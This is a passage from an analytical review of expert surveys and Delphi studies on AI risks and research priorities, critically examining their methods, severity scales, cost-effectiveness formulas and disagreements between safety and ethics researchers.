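O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or $10 billion because it was concrete and experts from different backgrounds could understand it. They compare it to the numerical safety goals of nuclear regulators. The threshold works well for a cyberattack on a power grid, but less well for harms that are small for each person and spread over many people, such as a lending program that discriminates or a chatbot that reveals private information. These harms might cost more than $10 billion in total, but a respondent would have to do some research to find out.

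The survey can't show how specialists would have rated work on such harms, because all 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy received too few ratings, as did all four on systems other than language models, including robots. Their absence from the ranking doesn't mean that anyone rated them low. O'Brien and colleagues had noticed the shortage in some categories and invited another 45 experts in February, but this didn't bring in enough ratings. They think the large number of machine-learning academics may have led to too few views on privacy and fairness. The threshold may also have contributed, since a privacy researcher who opens a survey about mass deaths might reasonably decide it isn't meant for them.

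Specialists may also favour their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had published on the areas in question and asked them to rate the categories they knew best. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area that was both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but it is a weak one because respondents rated about ten areas each on average, mostly in their own field. It would be surprising if many had found nothing there worth funding.

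O'Brien and colleagues reply that asking everyone about their own field should make the bias more uniform. If everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the ranking is unaffected. There is some evidence that respondents weren't simply promoting their own work. The three people who rated areas in the theory of deep learning presumably chose that category because they knew it, yet they gave two of its four areas only 2.00 for importance.

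But nobody can check whether the bias was uniform, since the survey was anonymous and didn't link ratings to detailed expertise. Different people also rated different areas, so a strict group of raters would push its whole category down the list. O'Brien and colleagues propose recording each respondent's field next time. It would also help if everyone rated a few of the same areas, so that the organisers could identify strict and generous raters.

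The ratings are also getting old. The two-year period respondents considered is almost over, and O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that models trained to reason at length had already created new problems. The researchers would like to run a survey continuously.

### A 2026 ranking of security projects

In the largest expert panel of 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked only about the risks themselves, so the results don't show which research specialists rate as best value. The team recommends a separate Delphi study on the effectiveness and tractability of possible measures.

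The nearest successor to the 2025 survey covers only security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 experts at a workshop to rate the importance of 68 projects. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted the substantial efforts already under way. The formula was

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

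The added 1 stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. This is crude, because a fourth group might duplicate the others' work or supply the one thing they lack. But it accounts for existing work directly, whereas the 2025 survey prompted respondents to consider it only through the word "additional".

Gekker and colleagues also converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how they had described the ratings to the experts. A few top ratings can therefore outweigh general approval. If ten experts all rate a project 4, it scores 10. If three rate it 5 and seven rate it 3, it scores 30.7, even though its average on the original scale is lower (3.6). Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the change may amplify extreme ratings.

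| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, and the resource hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, ranked fourth for importance and had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. Its importance score was about five times the hub's, but the formula divides that score by roughly 2,000 and the hub's by about 4. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects how easy the projects are. A funder who followed it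 literally would fund the hub, which is a website, before any work on protecting models. Several of the projects that rank highly also aren't research.

Commercial interests are a more obvious concern here than in the 2025 survey. Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors and helped design the workshop, sells security testing and audits to AI companies. Specifications for security testing and protocols for audits both scored well. Gekker and colleagues disclose this commercial interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured anyone's business. Having the workshop experts give the importance scores offers some protection, but many of them came through the organisers' professional networks.

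Confidential computing came out as promising but difficult in both exercises, despite their different formulas. In 2025, seven specialists gave it 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability. In 2026, the workshop experts rated it highly with unusually little disagreement, while the separate group that judged effort expected it to be very difficult. A funder with $10 million should probably spend the money on other research, but a government with much more money has a good reason to look into confidential computing.

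## Which risks do experts put first?

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts about research and dangers together. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked a much larger panel of 272 experts about dangers alone. The panel gave the highest severity scores to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and weapons and cyberattacks.

### Who took part

The organisers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, found experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, put a volunteer form online, and used their professional networks. Of the 826 people invited by the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey, so as many as 109 of the 272 respondents may have come by the other two. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than others in their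 field, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The entry rules may have had a similar effect, because they required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. A university researcher who builds AI but has never worked on its risks would probably not have qualified.

The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only two people were in Africa. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

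The organisers took their list of 24 risks from an earlier review that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 classifications. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they claimed to know about, eight or nine on average. 163 people called themselves experts on the lack of transparency in AI, compared with 34 on environmental harm.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw how the others had answered and why, and could revise their own ratings. A total of 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues don't report whether the 58 who left had answered differently, or how far the averages moved between rounds. The later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Some experts did change their ratings, including one who raised education from "minimally"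 to "highly" vulnerable after reading others' comments, noting that schools hold sensitive records and often lack the staff to deal with incidents.

### How the severity scale works

The experts judged severity on five levels, each defined for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
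| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The organisers deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have imagined quite different measures.

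MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the formula for turning the points into a score. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities of the five levels, then

severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅.

The score treats every step on the scale as equal, although the number of deaths rises far more at some steps than at others. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, meaning 99 deaths at most, scores 3. A risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, also scores 3. The score is therefore a poor guide for anyone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes, and the probability of catastrophe is more useful.

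### The five highest scores

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

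"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own misdirected goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both categories.

In the business-as-usual scenario, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The scores for these five are too close to rank them.

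False information made the top five even though its chance of catastrophe was lower than that of some risks outside it, such as AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from such AI fell by eight points to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%. The panel evidently thought false information was more likely to do moderate harm.

Saeri and colleagues publish no results by discipline or region. Comparing disciplines would be difficult because different people rated different risks. The gap between the ratings for environmental harm and power centralisation, for instance, may partly reflect how readily each group of specialists gives high ratings.

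Every expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, and their choices were widely spread. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, roughly half the top risk's share. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th for severity. Perhaps experts in other fields worry about it more than specialists do, or perhaps the severity scale doesn't cover what worries them, such as weaker friendships.

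### What a 21.5% chance means

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) wrongly states in the rest of its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The 21.5% is the average probability of catastrophic harm from such capabilities, not the share of scientists who think AI could develop them.

As in the 2025 survey, an average can hide disagreement. If four experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and a fifth puts it at 95%, the average is 20.6%, almost the same as if all five had said 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most sharply about how likely catastrophe is, so the averages hide a good deal of that disagreement.

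The percentages summarise the experts' personal beliefs, because nobody has observed enough five-year periods with AI systems like these to count how often catastrophes happen. The intervals in the table estimate how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. They don't account for the whole panel being too worried or too relaxed. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so the count of 18 risks is less exact than it sounds.

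It is tempting to combine the figures. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

But the risks aren't independent, and one biological attack could count under several headings. The researchers therefore warn against combining the figures, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

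Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable, and cite guidelines for dams. But in a footnote they describe 10% as only a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. It is better to read the 10% figure as the footnote does, because engineers can partly check their estimates for dams against records of past failures, and the panel couldn't do that for most of these risks.

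### How the definition affects the numbers

A risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level for any one kind of harm, and some of these thresholds are much easier to reach than others. Treating a loss of $100 billion as equal in severity to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold for severe harm, 100 deaths or $10 billion, implies $100 million per life. American regulators have usually valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, about 100 times the first figure and a tenth of the second.

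The financial threshold for a catastrophe is low. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing. Other panellists thought that cyberattacks and scams had already passed the threshold, counting losses of $20 billion a year over five years. The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks therefore combines fears of mass death with estimates of what cybercrime costs, and readers can't separate the two.

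The organisers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after experts who tested the questionnaire said it was too low. They kept $10 billion as the upper limit of the "severe" level, so a loss of $50 billion falls into no level, and one expert asked which to choose for such a loss.

Panellists also differed on whether to count all harm involving AI or only the additional harm it causes. One cited a medical formula that works less well for some patients, who then miss out on kidney transplants. Should the deaths be compared with those in a world without the formula, or in one where doctors use an expensive blood test that the same patients can't afford?

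Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these are for events that kill at least 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues found better agreement with estimates from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude", which still allows a tenfold difference. They also note that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do.

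### Why the worst risk may not need the most research

O'Brien and colleagues' promise score combines importance and tractability. A funder also has to allow for research that others would do anyway:

benefit = expected harm × share of it the research would prevent × chance that nobody else would do the research.

The panel's answers help only with the expected harm.

In a hypothetical case, a funder can spend $10 million either on protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks or on detecting dangerous mistakes in AI translation at hospitals.

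| | Power grids | Hospital translation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm over five years | $50 billion | $2 billion |
| Share the research would prevent | 0.1% | 4% |
| Chance nobody else would do it | 20% | 90% |
| Benefit | $10 million | $72 million |

The risk to power grids is 25 times larger than the translation risk, but research on it would only just repay its cost. Many companies already work on grid security, so one of them would probably do the same study anyway. The translation project would prevent about seven times as much harm as the grid study. If someone proposed a grid project that would prevent more than 0.72% of the harm, the funder should choose that one instead.

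Competitive dynamics may be an example of a severe risk that doesn't need much technical research. The term covers companies or countries that race to release AI and neglect safety as a result. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the organisers, who calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Suppose two companies would both prefer to test their new models for another six months. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so neither waits. A better testing method wouldn't change this, because the companies already know they should test for longer. They need an agreement, or a law that applies to both.

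*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A shortage of people who want to slow down is therefore not the main problem either, but a researcher who holds this view can't make a competitor's laboratory slow down.

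The panel's figures point slightly in the same direction. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6% to 7%, while the chance from power centralisation fell only from 18.0% to 11%. Saeri and colleagues warn that a large fall may just mean that a risk had further to fall, but that can't explain this difference, because power centralisation started higher and fell less. The experts may have thought that practical measures work better against competition. The evidence is weak because the intervals are so wide, and it concerns action by companies and governments rather than research.

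Some research would still help, including work on the hardware the Singapore Consensus suggests for checking whether countries keep an agreement. One panellist suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurance company to set minimum safety standards and police its members. Economists and lawyers could study whether similar arrangements have worked in other industries, and whether a developer that stayed outside would undercut the rest.

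A problem that does little direct harm can also deserve a lot of research. One panellist gave the lack of transparency in AI a low chance of harm, reasoning that its effects appear under other risks. This is a reasonable way to fill in the questionnaire, but it isn't evidence against researching transparency. Tools that show why an AI system makes its decisions might let people catch discrimination, deception and medical errors. A funder who divided money among the 24 risks in proportion to their severity would undervalue such work.

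### Those exposed and those responsible

The experts also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on both vulnerability and responsibility. Vulnerability meant how much a group depends on or comes into contact with AI, and how badly a failure would hurt it. Responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a role in causing the harm.

| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
|---|---|---|
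| Users and other people affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Companies that supply computing power or data | 2 | Comparatively low |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4–5 for responsibility. The experts thought information, national security and finance were the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors. They rated health care highly vulnerable to discrimination, overreliance and loss of privacy.

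The experts agreed more about extreme ratings than about moderate ones, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The consensus rule explains part of this. It required 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it (the supplement gives 50% instead of 60%). When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the second condition is already nearly met. But the first condition is harder to meet there, so the rule probably isn't the whole explanation.

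Slattery and his colleagues see a problem in the mismatch between the people AI would harm and those who could prevent the harm. Such a mismatch is normal in itself, as when airline passengers face the danger of a crash and manufacturers and regulators have the duty to prevent one. Saeri and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries handle this with compulsory standards, liability and enforcement, but for AI these are new or missing. An AI developer that delays a release for safety pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

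This explanation is plausible, but it is the organisers' own. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents stronger controls, enforced rules and international coordination as implications that "experts point to", although choosing between policies wasn't part of the questionnaire. The panel also contained few people from the groups it held most responsible, and it is easier to assign a duty to someone else. Of the 227 experts who named their type of employer, nine worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments.

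The mismatch suggests a need for research on incentives, mostly in law and economics. Researchers could compare countries with different liability rules to see whether the rules affect how long developers test their models or how many accidents they report. They could also study whether insurers know enough about AI to charge careless developers more. If insurers don't, compulsory insurance would compensate victims without making developers more careful.

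A second line of research would separate the three parts of responsibility, which the panel had to merge into one rating. One expert rated regulators "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another thought that a chatbot's maker shouldn't have to protect call-centre workers, since the call centre decides whether to replace them. Both may agree with their opponents about who can help and disagree only about who should. Saeri and colleagues similarly distinguish disagreements about who is vulnerable, many of which better evidence could settle, from disagreements about responsibility, which depend largely on values.

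The organisers plan to compare how much each risk worries the experts with what AI developers and other large companies do about it. They will work from public documents, according to MIT Sloan, so they may learn more about companies' promises than their actions.

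## How far do priorities agree across disciplines?

Nearly every expert panel asks for better ways to test AI. A panel's other requests depend largely on who its members are and what the organisers allowed them to discuss.

The table compares six exercises from earlier chapters with a Delphi study from 2019–20, which Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) describe in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*. A topic counts as a *priority* if it has its own item on an exercise's list or, where the experts gave scores, ranked near the top. It counts as *mentioned* if it scored lower or appears only as part of a broader item, and as *absent* if it isn't on the list. *Excluded* means that the organisers ruled the topic out or asked a question too narrow to include it.

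| Topic | 2015 agenda | 2017–18 panel | Stahl and colleagues | Robotics roadmap (12 urgent gaps) | O'Brien and colleagues | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Excluded |
| Transparency | Absent | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Priority | Mentioned |
| Human override | Priority | Priority | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Priority | Excluded |
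| Liability | Priority | Priority | Mentioned | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Employment | Priority | Priority | Priority | Absent | Excluded | Excluded | Priority |
| Bias | Absent | Priority | Priority | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Security | Priority | Mentioned | Priority | Absent | Priority | Priority | Priority |
| Loss of control | Priority | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Priority | Priority | Mentioned |
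| Environment | Absent | Mentioned | Priority | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Priority |
| Public trust | Absent | Priority | Priority | Mentioned | Excluded | Mentioned | Excluded |

Testing is a priority in all six exercises that could have included it, and transparency is a priority in five of all seven exercises. Bias is a priority only for the 2017–18 panel and the experts Stahl and colleagues consulted, two groups with many specialists in ethics or law. Loss of control is a priority only in the 2015 agenda, the 2025 ratings and the Singapore Consensus, where most of the contributors worked on AI itself.

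A few cells are debatable. The robotics roadmap counts as mentioning the environment because it calls for a second-hand market for robots, which would reduce waste. Employment counts as a priority for Stahl and colleagues' panel because "disappearance of jobs" averaged above 3.5 out of 5, although only three people had named it unprompted. Classifying such cells differently wouldn't change the result for testing or the split over bias and loss of control.

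### How scope creates agreement

The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research, and O'Brien and colleagues left governance and social questions out of their 105 areas. Neither exercise could therefore make liability or employment a priority, whatever its participants thought. Employment is a priority in four of the five exercises that could include it, which is strong support, though a count across all seven would make it look moderate.

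A narrow scope can also make a group look more united than it is. Suppose 12 engineers and eight lawyers each name the topic that most needs research. Nine engineers name testing and three name security, while six lawyers name liability and two name employment. Testing has the support of nine of the 20, or 45%. If the organisers limit the exercise to technical research, the lawyers may see little reason to attend. Without them, support for testing would rise to nine of 12, or 75%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

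The 2017–18 organisers did something similar when they decided, before inviting anyone, that security was too well known to need a consultation. The lack of emphasis on security in their column is therefore weak evidence of the panel's priorities.

A survey's definitions can also exclude a topic. One of the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues was harm to AI systems, in case they have welfare. But none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covered AI systems. The organisers told the experts to adapt the civil rights column, which several experts found difficult, and then left this risk out of their main chart.

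A narrow scope makes it easier for organisers to find suitable experts and lets those experts compare items of the same kind. But when the organisers of several exercises all leave a topic to somebody else, a funder who counts how often it appears will underestimate its importance.

### A Delphi study that found no consensus

In an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, Stahl and colleagues kept their scope wide, asking which ethical and human rights issues were most pressing and which measures should come first. From a list of 1,200 experts they invited 231, half of them women, from universities, companies, government and civil society. Most were European. The three rounds produced 41, 26 and 43 usable sets of answers.

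In the first round, which opened in October 2019, the experts answered five open questions. They named the three most important issues, existing ways of dealing with them, the strengths and weaknesses of those approaches, better alternatives, and criteria for choosing between measures. Lack of transparency came up most often (19 times), followed by lack of privacy and bias (17 each) and the loss of human decision-making (12). Only one expert mentioned physical harm. The experts proposed regulation more often than any other measure.

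The second round was much more demanding, requiring 273 scores from anyone who finished. The experts scored 39 issues from 1 to 5 for reach, significance and likely public attention. They also scored 52 measures for desirability, feasibility and probability. The project's own account, Santiago, Stahl and colleagues' *Delphi Study Report* (2020), lists misuse of personal data first among the issues, with an average score of 4.05, ahead of lack of privacy at 3.96. But Stahl and colleagues warn that differences below 0.15 are too small to support an exact ranking, so the order of these two issues means little.

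Regulatory measures scored lowest in this round. The 18 of them averaged 3.26, compared with 3.73 for the eight technical measures and 3.82 for the other 26, which included education and journalism. No regulatory measure reached the top 15. This is partly because the organisers averaged the three criteria, and the experts thought new laws unlikely (2.79 for probability). But regulatory measures also came last for desirability. Perhaps the experts liked the idea of regulation but disliked particular proposals, such as an EU register of advanced robots (2.85 overall).

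In the final round, each expert chose up to three of the 15 highest-scoring measures for immediate action. The table shows seven of the 15.

| Measure | Place in round 2 | Times chosen in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for systematic testing of AI | 13th | 16 |
| Frameworks, guidelines and toolkits | 4th | 13 |
| Stakeholder dialogue and scrutiny | 15th | 10 |
| Tools for checking labelled datasets | 10th | 9 |
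| Exchange of best practices | 2nd | 8 |
| Education campaigns | 3rd | 6 |
| Investigative journalism | 1st | 5 |

Only 37% of the experts chose the most popular measure. If they had all chosen at random, each measure would have received about eight choices, and a spread at least this uneven would occur roughly 6% of the time. The evidence that the panel shared any order of preference is therefore modest.

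The rankings also changed a lot between rounds. Journalism may have scored well in round 2 because it already exists and costs governments little, while testing methods scored well on desirability but less well on probability. Round 3 asked only about importance, which favoured testing. At least 17 of the 43 people in round 3 also hadn't given usable scores in round 2, and the answers were anonymous, so nobody can tell how many experts changed their minds.

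Stahl and colleagues expected the experts to agree on specific measures, and offer two explanations for the lack of agreement. One is that "AI" covers too many technologies to have a single set of problems and solutions. The other is that the problems and measures depend on one another. For example, protecting personal data affects whether a system discriminates, and a law on liability may rely on a technical standard. The researchers suggest that policymakers consider whole systems of companies, regulators and users instead of matching each problem with a measure.

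The study doesn't test this idea, sensible as it is, and there are simpler explanations. Santiago and colleagues point out that terms such as "stakeholder dialogue" are so vague that the experts may have understood them differently. They also think it was too ambitious to expect everyone to judge measures outside their own field. The organisers set no numerical threshold for consensus, so it isn't clear what result would have counted as consensus.

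The organisers didn't follow the panel either. Their project recommended stronger EU regulation and an EU agency for AI, based on its other research. Santiago and colleagues suggest the experts had settled on measures that were cheap, quick and politically easy. That may be right, but it means the organisers didn't treat the ranking as a guide to what would work best.

### Why two Delphi studies could reach opposite results

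The 2017–18 panel approved 32 statements, while Stahl and colleagues' panel couldn't agree on a top three. This doesn't necessarily mean the panels held very different views, since the first voted on whether each statement was right and the second had to choose between measures.

Suppose 43 experts think that all 15 measures on a list are worth taking. If the organisers ask whether they agree with each measure, every vote is 43–0, which looks like complete consensus. If the organisers instead ask each expert to pick three, and the choices are spread evenly across the list, each measure gets about nine votes and the results no longer show a consensus.

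Forced choice limits how much consensus is possible. The experts in the final round made 117 choices in total. A measure needed 29 choices to be supported by two-thirds of the panel, so at most four of the 15 measures could have done so.

The second-round scores support this explanation. Santiago and colleagues report that 36 of the 52 measures averaged 3.5 or more, so the panel rated most of them favorably. An agree-or-disagree vote would probably have produced a long list of approved measures. The 2017–18 study contains a similar clue, since its members also named different things when they had to say what mattered in their own words. Of its 33 original assertions, 19 came from one expert each.

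Other differences matter less. The 2017–18 panel was smaller, and its organisers gave failed statements a second chance by rewriting them. That panel also dealt mainly with research, while the later one dealt mainly with government and company policy. People may find it easier to agree that a question needs study than on what to do about it.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys in which everyone answers the same questions are a better way to compare groups. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one, with 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries who had written AI papers. The team collected the responses in June and July 2024 and published first results in University College London's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), so the two publications count as one survey. About 4% of the 99,516 people they emailed responded.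 Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

Respondents were asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their 3,718 written answers were sorted into categories, of which the most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias made up 4.5% and existential risk 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure and call it a corrective to AI safety research's attention to long-term risks. But the figure depends on how they divided the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, these five categories could make up as much as 12% of the answers, which would be more than malicious use. The total may be lower, because some answers fell into several categories.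 The more reliable finding is that no subject dominates under either grouping.

The groups within the survey differed, though not by much.

- Women named bias twice as often as men did (8% against 4%).
- Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%.
- Company researchers were slightly more worried than others about jobs (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%). Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations.

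An earlier survey seems to contradict this one, but both results can be true. The research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half put the chance at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher could give that answer and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed the perspective of people who expect disaster. His objection is reasonable, since asking people how likely extinction is makes them think about it.

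*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey comparing AI safety researchers with other specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5, and the table gives the average ratings for four of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
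|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups disagree much more about how large the danger is than about whether to work on it. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were overstated. The two Delphi studies differ in a similar way, because people with quite different views can support a general request for attention.

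The averages in the first column may not represent safety researchers in general. They are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Most of them came through a research fellowship that also funded the survey.

Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas behind the safety arguments. Most (63%) had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

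Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. He gave respondents a short passage, chosen at random from four, and most of their answers hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts would agree if someone explained the arguments to them.

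Researchers and the public agree more about AI's harms than about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers questions from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often selected disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as negative effects of AI. But 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the public. The researchers came from many countries and answered a year later, so small differences mean little, but a 30-point gap is too large to dismiss.

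### Do ethics and safety researchers work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms. They searched papers from 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords from each field, used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

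Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same category. A chain of co-authors connected only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

So there is a gap, but "schism", the paper's word for it, seems too strong, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in its network had used keywords from both fields. The paper also calls the connections fragile, because 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which is common in science, and has little to do with ethics and safety.

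Roytburg and Miller don't examine how separate two other branches of AI are, such as computer vision and language research, which would be a useful comparison. They acknowledge that people can read and use each other's work without writing together. Their figures are better evidence of who works with whom than of what researchers in the two fields think.

### Do near-term and long-term concerns compete?

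Some ethics researchers believe that long-term concerns damage their field by competing for limited money, skilled people and public attention. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". In this view, discrimination and surveillance are harming people now, often people who were already disadvantaged, while human extinction may never happen. If society deals with the largest imaginable danger first, it can postpone justice for these people indefinitely, because someone can always imagine a larger one.

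The usual reply combines the 2015 agenda's insurance argument with the fact that some protections take years to develop, so research has to start before there is a dangerous system that nobody can switch off. Safety researchers also complain that engineers can't easily act on a demand for justice or inclusion, because it doesn't specify what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument". It is true of some recommendations, but many are meant for employers, courts or governments, and engineers aren't the right people to judge those.

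Stahl and colleagues' panel gives the distraction argument some support. Its members ranked the "awakening" of AI fourth of 39 issues for public attention, but near the bottom for reach and significance. They evidently thought people talked about it too much, but none of these surveys measured whether that talk took attention away from bias or privacy.

Whether funding one concern takes money from the other depends on the funder. If a research council has a fixed budget for AI, funding a project on loss of control may mean not funding one on discrimination. A donor who gives only to prevent human extinction probably wouldn't have funded the discrimination project anyway. The distraction argument is therefore convincing for the research council but much weaker for the donor.

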